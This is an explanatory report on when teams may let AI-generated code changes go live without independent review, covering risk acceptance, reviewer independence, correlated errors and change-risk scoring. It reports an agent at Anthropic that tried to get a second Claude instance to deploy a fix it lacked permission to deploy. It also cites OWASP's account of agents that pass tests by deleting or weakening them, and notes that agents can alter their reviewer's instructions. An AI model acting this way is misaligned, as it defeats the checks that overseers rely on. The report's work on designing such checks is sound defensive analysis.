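# Accepting the risk of AI-generated changes that nobody has independently reviewed

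## What review does, and what it means to accept a risk

Most software companies have a second person read a change before it reaches customers, which engineers call code review. A change is any edit to code, configuration, infrastructure or data that will affect a running system. Code review works as long as people can read changes about as fast as other people write them. Coding agents are programs built on language models that edit files, run commands and submit finished work with little supervision. Teams that rely on them have more changes than people can read, so they must decide which changes may go live unread. The same decision comes up wherever AI systems produce work faster than people can check it, but the practice has gone furthest in software.

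### The path of a change

Suppose a company runs a service that emails invoices, and some customers have received the same invoice twice. An engineer asks an agent to fix the problem. The agent traces the duplicates to a retry that runs whenever the mail provider responds slowly. It adds a check that skips any invoice the database already lists as sent, and writes a test for the check.

The agent then opens a pull request, which proposes adding the change to the shared code and shows every line removed or added. (Engineers at Meta call a pull request a diff.) A server runs the automated tests. In a conventional process, another engineer then reads the proposal, asks questions, and approves or refuses it. Approval permits the merge, which adds the change to the shared code. Deployment then puts the new code on the machines that serve customers. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams,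 Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same sequence of peer review, automated tests, and a staged rollout that exposes the change gradually. Engineers then watch logs and other signals so they can undo a bad change quickly.

Suppose an agent edits the code, the tests pass, the pull request merges and the service deploys, all without another engineer's involvement. The change has not had independent review, which means examination before it takes effect by someone or something that did not produce it, can refuse it, and does not share its author's likely errors. A change without independent review is unverified, even if its tests passed.

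The invented fix shows why passing tests are not enough. Suppose the service marks an invoice as sent just before it contacts the mail provider. If the provider failed, the old code would try again, but the new check finds the mark and skips the invoice, so the customer never receives a bill. The agent's test passes anyway, because the agent wrote it with a simulated provider that never fails. The fix and its test came from the same mistaken idea of how the service works. An engineer who had dealt with mail providers might have spotted the problem quickly.

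### What review is for

Most engineers say they review code to catch that kind of defect. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, outcomes, and challenges of modern code review*, observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and classified hundreds of review comments by hand. They found that finding defects was the main motive for review, but that reviews were less about defects than people expected. Reviews also helped colleagues learn the code, keep track of each other's work and come up with alternative solutions. Adams and colleagues add that authors at Meta keep their standards up because they know a peer will look, and that engineers use review to coordinate their work across one very large shared codebase. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) includes governance in its list of purposes for review.

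Governance here mostly means separation of duties, an old bookkeeping rule that the person who requests a payment may not also approve it. In software, it means that no actor, human or machine, can change a live system alone. The rule guards against dishonest employees and hijacked agents as well as honest mistakes. Clinton, deputy chief information security officer at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a case from the company in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. When an alert fires, an agent reads the production logs, diagnoses the fault and sometimes writes a fix, but it has no permission to deploy one. After a model upgrade, this agent contacted another Claude instance over the company's chat system, on its own initiative, and asked that instance, which could write code, to push the fix. A human review gate stopped the request. Clinton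 concludes that an agent's limits must cover its access to other agents, and that a model's instructions are the wrong place to set those limits. The episode also shows that review has a use that has little to do with code quality, since it stopped a request that the agent's permissions had not prevented.

If a team drops review, tests and a staged rollout can take over part of the search for defects, and strict permissions can preserve some separation of duties. The understanding that people gain by reading each other's work is harder to replace. TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* covers a survey by TestMu AI, a software-testing vendor, in which 81% of teams admitted to merging AI-generated code that they did not fully understand. The vendor has an interest in a high number, and "fully" sets a high standard. Adams and colleagues examined how review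 spreads knowledge at Meta. They judge the trade-off favourable for now, because the diffs that Meta's automatic approval system handles differ from the ones people usually review. They warn that the balance may shift as automation expands.

### Accepting a risk

Letting the invoice fix through unread is a decision about risk, and risk managers have a standard vocabulary for such decisions. Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), set out four responses to a known risk:

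- Avoid it, by giving up the activity that creates it. In the invented example, the company keeps agents away from the invoice service and lives with the duplicates until an engineer has time.
- Mitigate (reduce) it, with safeguards that make harm less likely or less severe. Independent review is one such safeguard, and a rollout that starts with 1% of invoices is another.
- Transfer it, by sharing some of the consequences with another party, often an insurer. Some losses cannot move in this way, and Quinn and colleagues name customers' trust as one.
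- Accept it, which means taking no further action except to keep monitoring.

People can combine different responses to the same risk. Quinn and colleagues give the example of a driver who wears a seat belt and also buys insurance. Similarly, a team that skips review will usually reduce the risk with tests and a staged rollout, and accept the residual risk, which is the part that remains after all safeguards are in place.

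It can be reasonable to accept a risk even when it is likely to occur. In one worked example in the NIST report, a computer in a reception area is often left unattended. The chance of theft is 75% and the loss would be $2,000, so the exposure is $1,500. The owner confirms that the machine holds no confidential information and accepts the risk, and the entry cites a dated memo from a named person. Acceptance is reasonable here because the owner knows how small the loss would be. The exposure must also lie within the organisation's risk tolerance, the amount of risk its leaders have agreed to bear, so individuals cannot accept whatever risks they choose.

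ISO Guide 73, a risk management vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization, defines risk acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk". SNIA's *risk acceptance*, an industry dictionary entry, repeats the definition and adds that accepted risks remain subject to monitoring and review. One of the definitions in NIST's glossary entry *risk response* similarly requires an "intentional and informed decision" about an identified risk. Under either definition, a team cannot accept a risk it has not noticed.

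Two versions of the invented invoice example show the difference. In the first, the repository doesn't require review, the pull request merges overnight, and nobody learns that it went unread. In the second, the engineer responsible for invoices knows that the fix hasn't been reviewed and that its test covers only the case where the mail provider is working. She lets it run on 1% of invoices and checks the next morning that every customer in that group received a bill. The code is equally likely to contain a fault in both cases. But the first company probably won't learn about missing invoices until its accountants notice them, while the second has someone checking for them and someone accountable for them.

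Quinn and colleagues call the first version implicit acceptance. They use the term broadly, for a team that knows what to do but lacks the money as well as for a risk owner (the person who answers for a risk) who chooses to ignore it. They hold that "ignore risk" is not a legitimate option, because ignoring a risk amounts to accepting it passively. Many notorious incidents, they write, happened when senior leaders did not know that lower levels of management were accepting serious risks. The broad usage is partly justified, since the exposure is real whether or not anybody chose it. But it also counts cases with no informed decision as acceptance, which the ISO wording rules out. The narrower sense is more useful for unverified changes, because a team that merges unread code by default has taken on a risk without yet deciding anything about it.

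### More changes than reviewers

Default merging becomes tempting when the review queue grows. Adams and colleagues report that over one year at Meta, significant lines of code per diff merged by a human rose by 105.9%, and diffs per developer per month rose by 51%. They attribute more than 80% of the increase in diffs per developer to agentic AI. If both averages describe roughly the same work, each developer now accounts for about three times as many lines as a year earlier. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, though they don't say by how much, and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting.

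At Anthropic, which is further along, Claude writes about 80% of the code that the company merges, Clinton reports, and engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Once most developers were running several agents at a time, human review limited how fast the team could move. Anthropic now runs multiple review agents on every pull request and reserves human review for regulated or critical code. These are the company's own figures, and Anthropic sells Claude to software teams, so it has a commercial reason to present the arrangement as a success, though less reason to invent the bottleneck. GitLab, which also sells tools to developers, surveyed organisations and found that 85% agreed that AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it, according to ITPro's *Enterprises are shipping so much AI-generated code they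 can't control*.

Reviewers have more changes to check, and each AI-generated change may also take somewhat more back-and-forth. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

The most direct count of unreviewed AI-generated changes comes from public projects on GitHub, a site where developers host and share code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents from the AIDev dataset, all in repositories with at least 100 stars (a rough mark of popularity). *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) dates this set from 24 December 2024 to 30 July 2025 and lists the agents as OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. For each pull request,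 Duma and colleagues checked whether the public record contained any review, and whether people or AI agents had taken part in it. They then compared agents' and humans' pull requests within the repositories that had both. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Pull requests | Number | No recorded review | Review by AI agents only | Some human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
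| By agents, all repositories | 33,596 | 61.4% | 22.7% | 15.9% |
| By agents, repositories with both kinds | 9,616 | 28.9% | 41.0% | 30.1% |
| By humans, same repositories | 5,574 | 34.5% | 34.7% | 30.8% |

About 84% of the agents' pull requests show no human involvement. In repositories where both agents and humans were active (the lower rows), 69.9% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded human involvement, compared with 69.2% of the humans' own. The overall figure for agents is higher because of the remaining repositories, where the rate is roughly 90% by subtraction. So a project's habits seem to matter more than whether a machine wrote the code.

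People commented differently on agents' pull requests than on humans'. In repositories with both, about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool ("fix this", "run that"), compared with under 2% on humans' pull requests. Duma and colleagues sorted the comments with text-matching rules that agreed with manual labels in 96.5% of 800 cases. However, their category of human review is broad enough to include a comment that says only "thanks".

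The 84% is not the share of AI-written changes that went live unread. Duma and colleagues had to count a pull request as unreviewed if a maintainer inspected it and left no comment. They do not describe limiting the sample to merged pull requests, so it may include proposals that projects turned down. They also did not control for the size or complexity of the changes. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* explains that when a developer runs Codex, Cursor or Claude Code, the agent's pull requests appear under the developer's own account. The developer may have read the code beforehand.

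Agarwal and colleagues collected full pull-request histories from another set of public repositories and looked only at merged pull requests. The share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards 14% by early 2026, which is about the steady rate for human authors. In Duma and colleagues' data, the figure for human authors was 69%. AI cannot explain this gap, because both figures are for human authors. The two teams sampled different projects, one counted only merged work, and they may have counted different things as review, so neither figure is safe to quote as the general rate of unreviewed code.

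Even the improvement depends on who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the developer who had invoked the agent was the only person who examined the code. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' work receives more independent review than humans' work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

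## Deciding whether a change has been independently verified

Agarwal and colleagues' figures changed direction depending on whether the developer who launched an agent counted as a reviewer of its work. A team needs a way to settle that question for any check it relies on. The definition of independent review contains four tests:

- A different actor. The reviewer did not produce the change.
- Different information. The reviewer examines the change itself and can compare it with something the author did not supply, such as a past incident or knowledge of how a supplier's system behaves.
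- Different likely errors. The reviewer would probably not make the same mistake as the author.
- Power to refuse. The change cannot go live while the reviewer objects.

It is usually easy to tell whether a different actor performs the check and whether that actor can reject the change. Differences in information and likely errors are matters of degree, so two careful people may rate the same check differently.

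### Six common checks

| Check | Different actor | Different information | Different likely errors | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person who prompted the agent reads the change | Partly | Partly | For coding mistakes, not for mistakes in the request | Yes |
| The same agent re-reads its work | No | No | No | No |
| Tests the agent wrote | No | No | No | If a failed test blocks the merge |
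| A second model | Yes | Depends on what it receives | Partly | Only if the team grants it |
| Static analysis or formal proof | Yes | Yes, if the agent did not write the rules | Yes, within those rules | If a failure blocks the merge |
| A colleague reads only an AI summary | Yes | No | Yes, but with little to apply them to | Yes |

The person who prompted the agent did not write the code, but the agent worked from her understanding of the problem. Suppose that in the invented invoice example, the engineer proposed the fix herself and asked the agent to skip every invoice that the database lists as sent. She believes this status means that the mail provider accepted the message, but the service sets it just before contacting the provider. The diff does exactly what she asked, so she approves it. Her review might well catch errors in how the agent carried out the request, such as a deleted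 file or a reversed condition, but it is unlikely to catch an error in the request itself.

An agent that rereads its own work has the same beliefs as before and usually the same conversation in its context. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether a fresh conversation helps. A Claude model wrote 30 short pieces of work in Korean (Python code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. Song then scored reviewers by F1, which combines the share of findings that match planted errors with the share of planted errors found. The same model scored 27.1% when it reviewed in the original conversation and 28.6% in a fresh one, a difference that is not statistically significant. A second pass in the original conversation scored 21.7%, significantly worse than the fresh conversation. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Song has no raw model output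 for the same-model reviews, so these results are tentative, but they provide no evidence that asking an agent to look again adds much independence.

Anthropic uses same-session review to supplement its required review, which happens once the pull request is open. Clinton describes a plugin that reviews code for security problems while Claude is still writing it.

Tests that the agent wrote have the same weakness, and they are easier to mistake for evidence. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, warns in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that agents sometimes get tests to pass by deleting the failing ones, weakening what they check, or replacing the code under test with a simulation. It says a passing suite from the agent that wrote the code offers "no independent assurance". Tests that colleagues wrote before the agent started are better evidence, provided the agent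 has not edited them. OWASP recommends automatic rules that flag deleted tests and any fall in the number of assertions, the lines that specify the correct result.

Static analysis tools examine code without running it and report patterns that match known faults. A formal proof shows mathematically that code meets a written specification. Neither depends on the agent's judgment, but each covers only what its rules or specification mention. For example, a proof that the invented service never sends an invoice twice would succeed on the faulty fix, even though the fix leaves invoices unsent. If the agent also wrote the specification, the proof may only show that the code matches the agent's misunderstanding.

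A colleague who reads only an AI-written summary has the opposite problem. He could refuse the change, and he may know plenty about mail providers, but he can't learn from the summary when the service sets the mark. OWASP advises against approving agents' pull requests from the description alone. Agents often edit files outside the task, and reviewers who concentrate on the requested change miss those edits. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026), the technical lead at Bashi AI, a London financial software startup, surveyed the company's two engineers. Both said that review mattered when it tested a change against something outside the diff. Two colleagues are a tiny sample, but their answer fits the invoice case, where the diff alone looks correct.

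### Whose approval counts

GitHub's Copilot includes a coding agent that opens pull requests when someone asks it for work. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, that person's approval does not count in a repository that requires approvals, and another reviewer must approve. GitHub therefore treats the requester much like an author. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, 40.1% of agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who invoked the agent. If every platform applied GitHub's rule to every agent, those pull requests would still need an approval.

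The rule works only when GitHub's records show who did what. Many agents open pull requests through a developer's account, and an approval from a second account does not prove that a second person reviewed the change. At Bashi AI, the only approval on 27% of merges in one period was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account.

By default, GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, leaves comments that do not count towards required approvals. On 1 September 2026 GitHub announced a setting, in public preview, that lets Copilot approve pull requests. *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (GitHub, 2026) explains that administrators can turn on approvals that count for an organisation or a single repository, and that repository administrators can restrict them to chosen file paths. Enterprise administrators can only keep approvals off everywhere or let each organisation decide.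 New commits cancel Copilot's approval, just as they cancel a person's. Every Copilot review now also assesses whether the pull request is ready to approve, but this assessment does not count as an approval.

Five days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended full automatic reviews to pull requests from Copilot's coding agent. The announcement of the approval setting mentions no exception for these, so Copilot may be able to approve its own code. The reviewer also takes its custom instructions from the branch under review. GitHub does this so that developers can test new instructions before merging them, but it also lets an agent change the reviewer's instructions in the pull request being reviewed. OWASP advises teams to require explicit approval for any edit to instruction files.

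SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification for software supply-chain security, does not count AI reviewers. At Level 4, the highest level for source code, SLSA's *Source* requires "two or more trusted persons" to agree to a change to a protected branch before submission. A trusted person is a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. The two can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. One colleague must therefore approve an agent's work if a developer uploads it under her own name, and two people must approve it if the agent uploads it itself. SLSA does not exclude the person who requested the work from being one of the two, but someone else must always agree.

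SLSA also requires approval to cover the final version of a change, so reviewers must look at anything added during the review. This matters for agents, which often push more commits while a review is under way. Each approval applies only to one context, such as one branch of one repository. The system must show reviewers clearly what accepting the change would do, and a summary alone would not meet this requirement.

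SLSA lets an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from two-person review. Its examples are migration bots and Dependabot, which updates the outside packages a project uses. A robot qualifies only if nobody can unilaterally influence its identity or code. A coding agent that takes instructions from files any contributor can edit fits that condition poorly. The exemption only gives permission to merge, so the robot's changes remain unreviewed.

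SLSA's Level 4 mainly guards against one person slipping something harmful into the code. Its rule covers who acted and who could refuse, but not how likely the reviewers are to make the same mistake, so two trusted people who share a misunderstanding still satisfy it.

### When reviewers miss the same defects

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share *m* of defects. If their misses are unrelated, both miss a share *m*². If their misses are related, the share that both miss is

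*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when one reviewer's miss tells you nothing about the other's, and 1 when they miss exactly the same defects. To derive the formula, give a reviewer a score of 1 for each defect missed and 0 for each defect caught. Each reviewer's scores average *m*, with variance *m*(1 − *m*), so the covariance of the two sets of scores is ρ*m*(1 − *m*). The share that both miss is the average product of their scores, which equals *m*² plus that covariance.

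If two reviewers each miss 20% of defects, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss 4% of defects when ρ is 0 and 12% when ρ is 0.5. The number of additional defects the second reviewer catches is proportional to 1 − ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it and a correlation of 1 reduces it to zero.

Reviewers can have correlated misses without talking to each other, because some defects are hard for everyone. If half of all defects are easy, and each reviewer misses 5% of those and 35% of the hard ones, each misses 20% overall. Even if two reviewers work entirely separately, 6.25% of defects get past both, rather than the 4% expected if their misses were uncorrelated. This corresponds to a ρ of about 0.14.

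In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a computer takes the majority answer. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. In their experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, working from the same specification and without communicating. Knight and Leveson ran the programs on a million random inputs and found that they failed together significantly more often than independence would predict. Later work by the same team traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, especially in the geometry. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes the original experiment and repeats it with AI.

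Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed a 200-case entry test and were then run on a million inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 115 times, but the researchers counted 429 such inputs. In 158 pairs of programs from different agents, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs used the circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Switching vendor or programming language did not reliably prevent that mistake.

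Taking a majority vote among three programs still reduced average failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs, although one very bad program accounts for more than half of the starting average. The experiment covers one specification and concerns writing code rather than reviewing it. It is relevant to review because a reviewer who misreads a requirement the same way as the author has no reason to object.

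### How much models' errors overlap

Broader studies also find that language models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of multiple-choice answers, found that when two models on one leaderboard both answered a question incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance.

Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and warned that this is happening just as people rely more on AI to check AI. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, though some answers had probably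 leaked into the training data. These figures are not values of ρ for code review, because none of the studies counted missed defects.

Song's experiment allows a rough estimate of ρ. In one run, the Claude model in a fresh session found 56 of the 150 planted errors and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. They found 35 of the same errors, and both missed 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54, so ρ is roughly 0.3 in a version of the formula that allows for different miss rates. Only a third of the material was code, and the counts of found errors came from an automatic matcher that nobody had audited by hand.

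One Claude review plus one GPT-5.4 review found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two Claude reviews. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the gain may come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than from mixing models.

A reviewer can also be different and still perform poorly. In Song's data, Google's lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash overlapped least with Claude but had the lowest F1 of the outside models. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that asking a model to explain its verdict or propose fixes can make it more likely to criticise correct code. For similar reasons, *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) counts the faults a reviewing model introduces separately from those it fixes.

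Clinton is more optimistic about Anthropic's review agents. Each has a narrow focus and can look up past incidents, and he writes that they "do not share biases and blindspots". The narrow focus probably helps, because an agent looking only for leaked customer data will examine different lines from one looking only for slow database queries. Records of past incidents also give both agents information that the code's author may not have had. But Clinton offers no measurements, and he describes Claude as both the main author and the main reviewer of the company's code. Agents built on one model could make the same wrong assumption about how mail providers behave, even if their assignments differ. They would also all miss a defect that falls outside every assignment.

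Even *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents supersede human inspection, acknowledges that a model family may miss the kinds of vulnerability it tends to write. It recommends requiring several reviewing agents, potentially on different models, to agree before a change goes through.

Teams can measure how much two reviewers' misses overlap. Anthropic already tries to slip malicious changes past new review agents before trusting them. A team could plant 100 known defects, then count how many each reviewer misses and how many both miss. If each misses 20 and both miss 10, the correlation between their misses, ρ, is (0.10 − 0.04) / 0.16, or about 0.38. A hundred defects give only a rough estimate, and planted defects may be easier to spot than real ones.

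### Labelling a change

Since no two reviewers are perfectly independent, a label has to allow for checks that cover some kinds of error and not others. Three labels are enough for most teams:

- Verified: before the change took effect, at least one reviewer met all four tests for the whole of its final version.
- Partly verified: a check with the power to refuse met the other tests for some kinds of error, but left others open. The label should name what remains unchecked.
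- Unverified: no check met the tests for any kind of error. The agent's own tests, its second look at its own work and a colleague's approval of a summary all leave a change here.

A change normally counts as verified when a colleague reads the full diff and applies her own knowledge of the system. It counts as partly verified when the requester reads it carefully or when it passes static analysis that can block a merge. Review by a second model that can block a merge also counts as partial verification, unless the team has measured how many defects both the model and the author miss and has decided beforehand how many it will accept. That limit is a judgment, and some teams will refuse to set one. OWASP tells developers not to treat AI approval as a substitute for human review, and a team aiming for SLSA Level 4 needs two people regardless of its measurements.

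Comments from a reviewer who cannot reject a change do not by themselves affect whether it counts as verified, though they may help someone who can reject it. New commits make a change unverified again until someone checks the final version.

In the invented invoice example, suppose the engineer who prompted the agent reads the diff, and a model from another company also reviews it, with the power to block it. Neither review covers what happens when the mail provider fails. The label should read "partly verified: behaviour during mail provider failures unchecked". The team can then ask a colleague who knows the provider to examine that case, or decide whether to accept the risk.

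## Rating a change by how much damage it could do

Suppose the agent's fix in the invoice example is ready on a Friday afternoon. It is 180 lines long, including its test, and changes the retry logic in a service that emails invoices to 40,000 customers. The only colleague who could review it is away until Monday. The engineer can hold the fix over the weekend, while some customers keep getting duplicate invoices, or release it without knowing how it behaves when the mail provider fails. Her choice depends partly on how much harm the fix would do if it were wrong, which engineers call its blast radius.

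Blast radius is separate from the chance of error. The invoice fault is less likely to do harm because it matters only when the mail provider fails, and the provider may well run smoothly all weekend. The blast radius is the damage if the provider does fail: customers never receive their bills, and the company doesn't find out for weeks. It helps to rate the two separately because tests and review reduce the chance of error, whereas a staged rollout limits the damage. Small chances are also hard to estimate, while a team can usually find out who uses a service and whether it has backups.

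The number of lines changed measures neither. A one-line edit to a permission can expose every customer's records, and renaming a variable can touch 2,000 lines without altering what the program does. Line counts have a mixed record even as a guide to the chance of error. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) trained models to pick out the 149 of 2,980 changes at Amazon's Prime Video that had caused incidents. A model given only measures of volume, such as lines added and files changed, reached an F1 score of 0.565, while one given only measures of the code itself, such as how many branches it has and how deeply they nest, reached 0.809. Those code measures include file length, so size still plays some part. An older study that Kurup and colleagues cite also found the size of a change to be among the best predictors of defects. A team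 has reason to be suspicious of a very large change, but it shouldn't assume that a small one is safe.

### A scale with four parts

The illustrative scale below scores a change from 1 to 3 on reach, reversibility, time to detection and access. The change rates low if no factor scores 3, medium if one does, and high if two or more do.

| Part | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | A few customers, or one internal tool | Many customers of one service | Most customers, or systems that other systems depend on |
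| Reversibility | Full repair within minutes | Full repair within hours, or some work by hand | Repair takes days, or is never complete |
| Time to detection | Minutes, through an automatic alarm | Within a day | Longer than a day |
| Access | No money, personal data or credentials | Some money or personal data | Credentials, unrestricted payments or personal data in bulk |

Counting the 3s works better than averaging, because an average lets three mild scores hide one that nobody could undo. Whoever does the rating should score the worst outcome that they can plausibly describe. Here are five invented changes:

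| Change | Reach | Reversibility | Detection | Access | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword a button on a settings page | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Low |
| Update an outside package that formats dates in one service | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Medium |
| Change the code that logs customers in | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | High |
| Delete old customer records from a database | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | High |
| Push a configuration setting worldwide at once | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | High |

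The ratings apply to these particular changes, and a similar-looking change may score differently. Interface text would rate higher if it stated a price or asked for consent to share data. The date package's access score depends on the service it runs in, because its code has the service's permissions however trivial its job. A login fault that locks everyone out will set off alarms within minutes, but one that lets strangers in may go unnoticed for months, and nobody can take back the data they copied.

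The damage from a deletion is easy to underrate because a missing record may go unnoticed until someone needs it, and by then the backups may have expired. A deletion can also be part of a change that looks like routine maintenance. Cloudflare (2026), whose network carries traffic for many websites, had an outage on 20 February 2026 after it automated the removal of customers' address ranges, which its staff had previously done by hand. The automation was part of a programme to make its configuration changes safer.

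A bad worldwide setting usually shows up at once, so it scores 1 for detection. It scores 3 for reversibility because it may disable the machines that have to receive the correction.

The invented invoice fix scores 2 for reach, since it serves many customers of one service, and 2 for access, since it handles bills but cannot move money. It also scores 2 for reversibility. Engineers could resend the missing invoices, but they would first have to find them by comparing the company's records with the mail provider's, because the database lists them all as sent. It scores 3 for detection because few customers report a missing bill, though they complain quickly about a duplicate. The fix therefore rates medium.

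### File paths and learned scores

Nobody can fill in a table for every change at a large company. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a company where engineers submit tens of thousands of diffs a day, a small fraction of which cause severe incidents. The simplest way to automate the rating is by file path, for example by rating any change in the login or payments folders as high risk. Such a rule is predictable and easy to run, and anyone can read it.

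Meta once used path rules to decide which diffs to hold back during code freezes, the periods around events such as Black Friday when it restricts changes. It dropped them, according to *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024), partly because experts had to choose the paths by their own judgement of risk and update the list by hand. The rules also treated every edit to a listed file alike, even one that only added a comment and so could not break anything.

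Meta replaced the list with the Diff Risk Score (DRS), a model's estimate of how likely a diff is to cause a production incident. The first version was a logistic regression, which combined about a dozen weighted predictors into a probability. These included how many files the diff touched, whether those files had a history of incidents, whether they belonged to a critical service, and how experienced the author was. A later version uses a language model that reads the diff's title, test plan and code. Abreu and colleagues trained it on past diffs labeled by whether they had caused an incident, and the score is the probability it assigns to the "incident" label.

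They tested both versions on 181,052 diffs from one organisation within Meta in the summer of 2023, of which 305 had caused incidents. The table shows what share of those 305 each version would have caught.

| Riskiest diffs held back | Caught by logistic regression | Caught by trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (the weekend setting) | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% (periods of medium impact) | 27.9% | 42.3% |
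| 50% (periods of high impact) | 84.6% | 88.5% |

Holding back 5%, 10% or 50% of diffs at random would catch the same share of the incident-causing ones, so both versions are useful, though far from complete. The half of the diffs that the language model ranked safest still contained 11.5% of the incident-causing ones, or about 35 in three months.

Meta sets its DRS thresholds as percentiles. At P5, only the 5% of diffs with the lowest predicted risk qualify, and at P50, the lowest 50% do. Adams and colleagues report that Meta's automatic approval process defaults to P5 for diffs that people write and P20 for diffs from most AI sources, but allows P50 for AI tasks with good safety records.

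They illustrate the score's use with an example in which flagging 10% of diffs catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes and 20 of them would cause incidents, which is close to the rate in Meta's test. The model flags 1,000 changes, including 12 of the 20. A flagged change is then about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, but 988 of the flagged changes are harmless and eight harmful ones go unflagged. The 60% is well above the 42.3% that Abreu and colleagues measured, so it is safer to read it as an illustration than as a result.

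Meta (2025) credits DRS with letting engineers merge more than 10,000 changes during a partner event in 2024, when a freeze would previously have blocked them. Meta says the effect on production was minimal but gives no figure.

A learned score has limits as a measure of potential damage. DRS predicts whether an incident will happen, and its training labels treat a brief fault in one feature the same as a day-long outage. A percentile also only ranks changes against each other. If all the work from a team's agents became riskier and the team recalculated the ranking, P20 would still let a fifth of it through. The author's experience is also a doubtful predictor when an agent submits work through a senior engineer's account, because the score would be based on the engineer's record.

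Most companies also have too few incidents to train a risk model on. Abreu and colleagues used 1,981 incident-causing diffs. Kurup and colleagues had only 149, even though their data came from one of the world's larger streaming services. On current evidence, asking a general-purpose model to judge the risk directly is a poor substitute. In the Prime Video study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, caught 78% of the risky changes when given a few examples, but about five in six of its warnings were false. Newer models may do better.

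File paths show what a change can touch, such as payments or passwords, so they are better for rating potential damage than learned scores, which are better for estimating the chance of error. A team can sensibly use paths to set a minimum rating and a learned score, where one exists, to decide which changes within each rating need attention first. Meta blocks changes to certain paths from automatic approval, whatever their score.

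### Three outages that began with data

Path rules and DRS both rate code changes. Meta says these are the largest cause of its incidents. It also says that configuration changes are another large category, and that its models for rating them are at an earlier stage. Three of the best-documented outages of recent years began with configuration or other data. In each case, the company released code gradually but let data spread almost at once.

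CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent out new rules for recognising attacks on Windows machines. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the rules could refer to 21 fields, while the software on each machine supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules accepted anything in the last field, so the software had never read it. One of the new rules checked that field, which made the software read past the end of its list of values and crash Windows.

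CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) shows how the company had rated rule updates. New software versions went first to its own staff, then to early adopters, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. Rule updates had no such stages, and CrowdStrike released the faulty one partly because four earlier sets of rules had caused no trouble. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then the update had crashed about 8.5 million devices, according to a Microsoft estimate in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. That was under 1% of Windows machines, but they included computers at hospitals and airlines, so the percentage of devices affected was a poor measure of the update's reach.

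Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 began with a policy record that had blank fields. Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduces Google's incident report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). Two weeks before the outage, Google had added a feature to the system that checks whether each request is authorised and within its quota. Google released the code region by region, but the faulty part never ran during the rollout because only a new kind of policy could trigger it. When someone added such a policy, Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds, and the checking system crashed in every region.

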